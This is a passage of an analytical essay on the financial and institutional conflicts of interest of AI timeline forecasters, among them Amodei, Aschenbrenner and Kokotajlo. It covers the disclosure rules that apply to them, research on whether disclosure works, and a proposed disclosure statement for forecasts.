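Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price (The Korea Times, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). One of them, Jack Clark, leads Anthropic's in-house think tank. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* puts each founder's shares at more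 than $20 billion, so a forecast that raised the share price by 1% would make each of them about $200 million richer. Ordinary employees also own shares, and could sell 10% of them on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

Critics often say, plausibly, that AI executives predict short timelines because it helps them raise money. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, although its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Investors will pay that much only if they expect enormous growth, which is easier to believe in if AGI seems close.

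Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Wilcox (2026), in the partisan opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic of using frightening predictions to win rules that would hurt its rivals, especially those that give their models away. But Amodei's warning probably had a financial cost. He and Altman both spoke of slowing AI down that September, and their comments made investors more worried about a slowdown, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). Someone who only wanted a high price for his shares would be unlikely to call for limits on his industry just before selling them.

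The *AI 2027* team had a smaller but similar conflict. One member, Jonas Vollmer, worked at Macroscopic Ventures, a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic. Scott Alexander announced this on Astral Codex Ten as a point in the team's favour, calling the investment a more practical kind of successful forecasting. The investment did show foresight, but it also gave Vollmer's firm a reason to want others to value AI companies highly. Anthropic was worth $60 billion when Alexander wrote, and its value at the offer price was 25 times that. Any shares the firm kept rose somewhat less, because Anthropic has issued many new ones since.

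Nonprofits such as MIRI and the AI Futures Project depend on donations, and donors probably give more readily when a danger seems close. Some donors have stakes of their own. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed journalists in newsrooms such as the Guardian's. Moskovitz was also the main funder of Open Philanthropy when Ajeya Cotra wrote her timelines report there, though that was in 2020, before Anthropic existed. This doesn't show that a donor changed anyone's conclusions, but readers can't consider the possibility without knowing who the donors are.

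Critics of AI forecasts also have interests. Véliz's newsletter, in which she advises readers to ask who benefits from a prediction, offers paid subscriptions. She wrote that she had received dozens of press requests within a couple of days of that September's warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. A writer whose paying readers are sceptical of AI may lose subscribers by admitting that it is advancing faster than she expected, and a campaigner may lose donors by admitting that it is advancing more slowly. Saffron Huang criticised *AI 2027* while working for Anthropic, a company whose plans the scenario makes look dangerous. The income at stake is tiny next to the value of a founder's shares, but it may matter just as much to the people who depend on it.

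### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's financial interest is unusually large and well documented. In the month he published *Situational Awareness*, he talked on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast about launching an investment firm, so attentive readers could have known of his plan. The fund bought shares in companies that would benefit from an AI boom and bet against some that might lose from it. Its assets peaked at $45 billion, then fell to around $10 billion in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026).

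The fund nearly collapsed because it had borrowed heavily. An investor who uses only his own money can wait years for others to accept his forecast, but one who has borrowed may have to repay his lenders as soon as prices fall. He therefore needs other investors to agree with him soon, whatever happens in 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner compared the July losses to a bank run. Only days earlier, he had reported a 439% return for the first half of the year and invited investors to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund has since stopped borrowing.

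American law requires large fund managers to report many of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Aschenbrenner's latest filing, from 16 November, shows what the fund held on 30 September. The largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for the Chinese company Tencent's news service, gives the total as $1.58 billion. About two-thirds of that is options to buy shares, which the filing lists at the full value of the shares. The fund probably paid far less for the options.

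The filing also omitted the fund's Anthropic shares, the holding most relevant to his forecasts. They didn't have to be listed because Anthropic was still a private company in September. If the fund still holds them at the end of December, they should appear in the filing due in February 2027. So far, outsiders have had to learn about the stake from journalists and Aschenbrenner's own letters.

In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He also reported that his fund had lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. A stock analyst then posted the letter online. Shares in SharonAI, which Aschenbrenner had praised in the letter, rose more than 50% after it circulated, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold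 Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.

SharonAI's shares had fallen 58% in October and a further 11% by mid-November. If the fund still owned the same shares, they were worth about $165 million before the letter ($441 million × 0.42 × 0.89), and a 50% rise would have added about $80 million. The shares might have recovered anyway after such a fall, and Aschenbrenner had written to his own investors rather than the public. Still, the size and timing of the rise suggest that a well-known forecaster can move a small company's share price without meaning to.

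Aschenbrenner is also married to Amodei's chief of staff. He told investors in a letter that the couple keep their work separate and don't share confidential company information, according to Báo Mới's *Bức thư gây chấn động từ nhân viên cũ OpenAI* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* discloses to readers near the top that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, and that the columnist doesn't consult him about articles or show them to him before publication. Readers can't verify either man's promise, but the public learned of Aschenbrenner's only because the letter leaked.

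am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* reports that he predicted a "civilization of alien geniuses" by 2028 unless governments ban AI. A ban would prevent that outcome and probably ruin his fund. He expects Anthropic's annual revenue rate to reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if governments impose heavy restrictions. A legislator who asks him about such restrictions should know that Anthropic is one of his largest investments and that he expects the restrictions to prevent most of its growth.

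### Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares

Kokotajlo took the opposite kind of risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's equity and released former employees from the promise. Refusing may have cost him nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that at the time.

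His refusal is good evidence that he cared more about speaking freely than about the money, but not that his dates are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's change of policy also means he should say whether he still owns shares in the company, since anyone who keeps them profits from the boom he is warning about.

### An interested forecaster can be right

A forecaster's stake gives readers a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Aschenbrenner may have bought AI shares because he believed his own essay, in which case the investment shows he was sincere. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that checks the essay's dated predictions, found most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined convincing, and the political ones less so. According to Todd's comparison, company heads have also predicted AI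 progress better than superforecasters since early 2025.

A forecaster's stake in a prediction makes it weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Suppose also that an executive would predict it 95% of the time if it were coming by then and 80% of the time if it weren't, because the prediction helps him raise money. His prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.48), or about 44%. If a disinterested researcher would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't, her prediction should raise the reader's estimate from 40% to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

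The executive's prediction is weak evidence for AGI by 2030, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that AGI must be far away. The executive may also have good arguments, which readers can judge without trusting him.

### What the law already requires

Financial regulators have dealt for decades with forecasters who have a stake in their forecasts. After the dot-com crash, investigators found that some analysts at investment banks had privately mocked shares they were recommending to the public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2003 with Regulation AC, which requires stockbroking firms' analysts to certify that their published research on a share reflects their personal views and to disclose whether any of their pay was linked to those views.

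Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, covers conflicts of interest. Analysts must disclose any financial interest that they or a member of their household has in a company they write about, and their firm must disclose whether it owns at least 1% of any class of the company's shares. Once the firm has rated a share for a year, it must also publish a price chart showing when it changed its rating or price target. Kokotajlo voluntarily publishes a similar history of his median forecasts.

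Article 20 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or distributes an investment recommendation to take reasonable care to present it objectively and to disclose their interests in the investments concerned. The rule applies to professional analysts and investment firms even when they only imply a recommendation, but to most other people only when they directly propose a particular investment.

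In 1995 the US Congress passed a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which protects forecasters instead of imposing duties on them. Investors generally can't win a lawsuit against a listed company over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when investors have little public record to check, and statements by companies that don't yet file regular public reports.

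The main American case on published investment advice is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, but he kept selling newsletters about shares, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled that the law on investment advisers exempts genuine publications that appear regularly and give every reader the same advice. It took "genuine" to mean disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and it noted that nobody had shown that Lowe was trading in the shares he discussed.

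Three forecasters could all predict AGI by 2030 and fall under different rules:

| Rule | Researcher's essay | Fund manager's essay | Chief executive's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation AC | No | No, unless the manager works for a stockbroker | No |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | No | No, unless the manager works for a stockbroker | No |
| EU Article 20 | Only if it directly proposes an investment | Possibly, if it recommends particular shares to the public | Only if it directly proposes an investment |
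| US safe harbour | No | No | Yes for a listed company, with warnings, but not in connection with its public offering |
| Investment adviser law after *Lowe* | Does not normally apply | Probably exempt towards general readers, but not towards the fund's own investors | Does not normally apply |

A researcher like Kokotajlo can therefore publish a timeline without disclosing anything, even if it affects the whole stock market. Aschenbrenner owes duties to his fund's investors, but these rules offer little to readers who aren't clients, and *Situational Awareness* was mostly about technology and national security. European law is more likely to cover his November letter, because it praised particular companies. But he would probably say he didn't write it for the public, and the rule applies only if the companies' shares trade in Europe.

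The safe harbour probably didn't cover Amodei in September, when Anthropic was still private. It can cover interviews he gives now if he includes the warnings, but it doesn't require him to mention his own shares. Anthropic had to disclose its executives' holdings in its prospectus, so the information is public, though few people who watch an interview will have looked it up.

Most of these rules apply only to statements about particular investments, although laws against fraud still apply to anyone who lies to profit from a share. A prediction like "AGI by 2030" is not about a particular company, but it gives investors a reason to buy shares in dozens of them. Regulators could extend the rules to cover such predictions, but a voluntary standard would be safer for free speech because no regulator would have to decide which opinions about the future count as financial advice.

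### Whether disclosure helps readers

The case for disclosure depends on readers correctly allowing for an adviser's interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate, while others earned more if they were too high.

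Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and $24.16 when they did. With disclosure, the guessers' average guess rose from about $16.80 to about $18.10, so they corrected for only about two-thirds of the extra $4 in the advice.

Cain and colleagues thought disclosure made the advice worse because advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned, and may exaggerate more to offset the skepticism they expect. An AI executive could likewise name an earlier date because everyone knows he is selling something. But the experiment with coins in a jar is a poor model of a public career, because its advisers were strangers who would never have to answer for their advice, while a forecaster who exaggerates in print may have to explain it years later.

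Some readers allow for conflicts better than others. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found in 2007 that large investors discounted share recommendations from analysts with a conflict of interest, while small investors tended to follow them literally. Readers can also overcorrect. In a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials and trusted a trial less if the summary named a drug company as its funder, even when the trial was rigorous. But in a 2019 experiment led by Leslie John, telling a medical journal's peer reviewers about authors' conflicts had no noticeable effect on their ratings.

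Disclosure seems to work best when it discourages people from having a conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. An independent forecaster can avoid a conflict by selling her AI shares, or limit it by promising not to trade for a set period before and after publishing. FINRA's rules once barred analysts from trading a company's shares from 30 days before they published research on it until five days after.

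A founder with $20 billion of shares in his own company can't easily avoid a conflict of interest. Readers can't rely much on his word, so he should give more evidence for his forecasts. If a company head bases a forecast on how quickly AI is improving inside his company, he could let outside evaluators check the figures.

### A disclosure statement for an AI timeline

A useful statement should be short enough to appear beside the forecast and specific enough for readers to see which way each interest might push it. Nadia, the hypothetical forecaster who set off an investment rush, might write:

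> I own about $40,000 of Nvidia shares, a tenth of my savings. My husband works for Google, which pays him partly in shares. Neither of us will trade AI shares from 30 days before this report until five days after it. I work for a nonprofit research group. Last year 60% of its money came from a foundation whose founder owns shares in Anthropic. The foundation read a draft but could not change it. It is also paying a public relations firm to promote this report. I worked for an AI company until 2024 and still have a duty of confidentiality. I know some things I cannot publish, but without them my median would still be within a year of this one. I wrote this for legislators and their staff. I support licensing for the most powerful AI systems, and would support it even if my median were ten years later. My past estimates are on the next page.

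Disclosing help with publicity lets readers judge how spontaneous a warning is. Wilcox complains that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and warned of catastrophe. Hiring help isn't a sign of insincerity, but the complaint would have been much weaker if Coxon or the firm had disclosed the firm's role first.

Confidential knowledge is the hardest item to disclose. Nadia can't forget what she saw at the company, and saying that it made her median forecast three years earlier would reveal something about the secret. If its effect is that large, she could say only that she knows relevant things she can't publish, and readers would have to trust her more than they would like. Her policy aims are easier to state, and knowing them helps readers notice if her estimates always move in the direction that suits her cause.

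A statement like this exposes her husband's job and her family's savings to strangers. It gives opponents an excuse to talk about her shares instead of her reasoning, much as the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment discounted rigorous trials. It is also a greater burden on an unpaid blogger than on a company with lawyers. Titotal, who found serious mistakes in the *AI 2027* model, writes under a pseudonym. If critics had to name their employers, some of the most useful might stay silent, especially those who work for the companies they criticise.

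The standard should therefore depend on the forecaster's influence and the size of their stake. A blogger with a few hundred readers could write one line saying whether she owns AI shares or works in the industry. A pseudonymous critic could give the same information without revealing their name. Nadia could give ranges instead of exact sums and say "a family member" instead of "my husband". Fund managers and company heads should have fewer exemptions, because they have more to gain and can afford the paperwork.

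AI companies could remove one obstacle to disclosure by letting former employees reveal the exit agreements they have signed. OpenAI's old agreement reportedly barred people who signed it from admitting that it existed. A former employee bound by such an agreement couldn't have told readers about having promised not to criticise the company, so the company would have seemed to have fewer critics than it did.
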